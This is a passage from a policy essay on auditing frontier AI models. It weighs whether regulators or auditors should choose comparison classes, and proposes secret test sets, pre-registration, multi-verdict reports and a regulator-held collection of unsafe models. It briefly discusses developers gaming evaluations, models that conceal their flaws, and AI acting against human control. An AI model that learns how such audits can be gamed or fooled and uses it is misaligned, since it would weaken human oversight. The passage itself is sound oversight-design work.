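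If regulators prescribe a class, developers may optimise against it. How serious this is depends on what a developer has to do to improve its result. If the baseline is a world without AI, a developer can reduce the harm its model really adds only by making the model less harmful, so publishing that baseline carries little risk. Publishing the tasks used to measure the harm is much riskier, because developers could train on them. A regulator can therefore name the class but keep the test tasks secret. Brundage and colleagues recommend private test sets containing marker data that can later reveal whether a developer trained on them. Letting developers choose the class doesn't avoid the problem, because they can optimise against whichever class is easiest.

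Using one class for every risk would also be a mistake. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* favors using added risk for harms that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, and total risk for harms that AI newly creates, such as an AI system acting against human control. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* similarly treats loss of control as a special case. Williams and colleagues say the right baseline may depend on context and objective. For models that people can download, Raman and colleagues reject any rule that judges each release only against the previous one, because the developer can't withdraw either model.

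These are good objections to prescribing a single class, but not to prescribing a short list with a class for each risk. The list still wouldn't cover risks that nobody had foreseen, so an auditor would have to choose the classes for those.

### One big mistake or many small ones

Critics of prescription worry most that a regulator's mistake would spread to every audit. Suppose each of 20 auditors, working independently, has a 10% chance of choosing a class that makes an unsafe developer look safe, while a regulator with more time and data has a 5% chance. If the regulator makes that mistake, all 20 audits go wrong.

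| | Auditors choose | Regulator names the class |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of bad audits | 2 | 1 |
| Chance that all 20 are bad | Practically zero | 5% |
| Chance that at least one is bad | 88% | 5% |

Which arrangement is safer depends on the harm. A country that could cope with two unsafe developers but not with 20 might prefer to let auditors choose the class. If one unsafe developer could cause a catastrophe by itself, the last row matters most, and having the regulator name the class is far safer even if the regulator is wrong 15% of the time. People who worry about a single disastrous release should therefore be less troubled that a prescribed class makes errors occur together.

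The auditors' independence is also doubtful. They may have learned from the same textbooks, and all of them have clients who would like a favourable verdict. But a regulator gives lobbyists a single target. Brundage and colleagues recommend that a body overseeing AI auditors have many board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries. They also favour a broad pool of auditors with different methods, partly to avoid a single point of failure. A regulator might struggle to reach the 5% figure too, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI.

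A regulator's mistake in choosing a class is easier to correct once someone notices it, because changing one rule corrects every later audit. But people may take longer to notice the mistake if every audit uses the same class, because nobody has a different result to compare.

### Naming the class before the results

Auditors could name the class before they see any results. This would remove much of the advantage of choosing freely, and the regulator wouldn't need to know the right class. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registering an audit's questions, metrics and criteria for success, which is an accepted practice in the sciences. For a comparison class, the auditor could file a dated note listing the members, her reasons for choosing them and the pass mark. If she later found a better class, as in the example of Larkspur's training data, she could add it but would have to label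 it as a later choice.

The weakness is that Larkspur has usually tested its model before the auditor arrives. If it already knows which of five classes makes it look best and persuades her to name that one, the filing only records Larkspur's choice, and the 67% figure still applies. So the auditor should choose without the developer's advice. She also shouldn't reveal her choice until she has been hired, so that developers can't pick an auditor for choosing a convenient class.

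### Reporting several verdicts

Another option is to report the verdict under every plausible class. In the earlier calculation with independent verdicts, an unsafe developer looks acceptable against exactly one of the five classes 41% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for a safe developer. One favourable verdict and four unfavourable ones are therefore strong evidence against the developer, even though the favourable verdict would look reassuring by itself. Overlap between the classes could make this evidence much weaker, but readers would still see the four verdicts that a selective report leaves out.

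In machine-learning research, *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* found that new methods win less often when compared against more baselines. It recommends two essential baselines for feature selection, a model that uses every variable and a very simple selection method. *Language Model Council* also suggests using several reference models. The equivalent for audits might be to require at least two or three classes and let the auditor add others.

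A short report on Larkspur's audit might look like this, with invented figures for the comparators:

> Larkspur's model had 20 serious failures in 10,000 tasks, or 2.0 per 1,000. This met the company's limit of fewer than 3 per 1,000. We ran each comparator on the same mix of tasks.

| Class | Failures per 1,000 | Difference for Larkspur (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkspur's previous model (default) | 2.5 | −0.5 (−1.8 to +0.8) | No clear difference |
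| Typical competitor | 5.0 | −3.0 (−4.6 to −1.4) | Safer |
| Best competitor | 0.8 | +1.2 (+0.2 to +2.2) | Less safe |

> We named all three classes on 2 March, before testing began. We added the two competitors because customers could buy their models instead. These findings lapse if Larkspur gives the model new tools or weakens its safeguards.

Larkspur's press office would presumably quote the second verdict and its critics the third. Both would be accurate, and a reader with the full table could see why they differ. The table also shows that a rate below 1 per 1,000 is possible, which readers could not learn from the company's limit or its previous model.

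The auditor has to test the comparators as carefully as she tests Larkspur's model. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve a type of equation faster than standard numerical methods. In 60 of them, the researchers understated how well the standard methods perform. If Larkspur's auditor ran the best competitor with poor settings and recorded 2.0 failures per 1,000 instead of 0.8, her verdict on Larkspur would no longer be unfavourable. A rule that names a class therefore also has to cover how auditors test its members.

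### A default that auditors can leave

A regulator could instead name a default class and let auditors depart from it if they give a reason. British corporate governance has used a similar rule, known as "comply or explain", since the 1990s. Under such a rule, an auditor who learned something unexpected could use a different class, and the others would not have to defend an ordinary choice.

The risk is that auditors can nearly always think of a reason to depart from the default class. Regulators can require them to report the default verdict too, so that a departure doesn't hide it. Regulators can also look for a pattern across many audits. If departures were as likely to hurt clients as to help them, 17 or more out of 20 would help the client only about 0.1% of the time. That record would justify an investigation, even if each explanation sounded reasonable.

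### Unsafe models held by the regulator

For calibration, the regulator could supply the reference class itself. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a partial precedent, in which NIST evaluates AI models on blind datasets. A regulator could go further by keeping a secret collection of models it knows to be safe or unsafe and sending them to audit firms without labels.

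The results would give each firm its own likelihood ratio. The regulator could publish these ratios, and anyone could use them to interpret the firms' later reports. A firm that passed almost everyone to please its clients would have a ratio close to 1.

The ratios would apply only to flaws like those in the collection, so if the regulator left out models that conceal their flaws, its mistake would affect every audit. The regulator would have to replace the models regularly because auditors would learn to recognise them. It would also have to protect them from theft because some would be dangerous. Firms should probably also test themselves on unsafe models that they have made or found.

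### A different rule for each role

Regulators have the most reason to prescribe the baseline. Choosing it mostly means deciding which risks the public should accept, and an auditor's technical skill gives her no special right to decide that. Brundage and colleagues mention a proposal that governments set a maximum level of risk in certain domains and let private bodies find efficient ways to stay below it. A regulator could do this for each listed risk and, as in the hospital example, also ask how much risk is added to today's market.

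The case for prescribing a calibration class is nearly as strong, but only as a minimum. Every audit firm should have to test itself on the regulator's models, because otherwise a weak firm could choose unsafe models that are easy to catch and report a high sensitivity. But the regulator shouldn't forbid harder models. A firm that finds a new kind of concealed flaw should be able to add it to its own calibration class without waiting for the official collection to change.

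Regulators have the least reason to prescribe the base-rate class. There are few developers, and a regulator has no better formula than an auditor for deciding which of them resemble Larkspur. Any single rule would also be unfair to someone. If it used each company's own record, a new company would have no class, and if it used all developers, a careful company would get no credit for its record. An auditor can avoid the problem by reporting the likelihood ratio and showing what it implies for several base rates. A regulator that has to approve or refuse a model must choose a base rate, so it should publish the one it uses. It could also help everyone by collecting incident reports from all developers on the same terms.

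For test situations, a regulator could prescribe part of the sample and leave the rest to the auditor. Half of the 10,000 tasks in Larkspur's audit could come from a common set, weighted to match what customers do, so that Larkspur's failure rate on them is comparable with Tansy's. The auditor would choose the other 5,000 and change them as she learned more. Brundage and colleagues consider such loosely structured testing essential for discovering new kinds of failure. Failures on her tasks shouldn't count towards the common rate, because she went looking for them, but the regulator could include similar tasks in the next year's common set.
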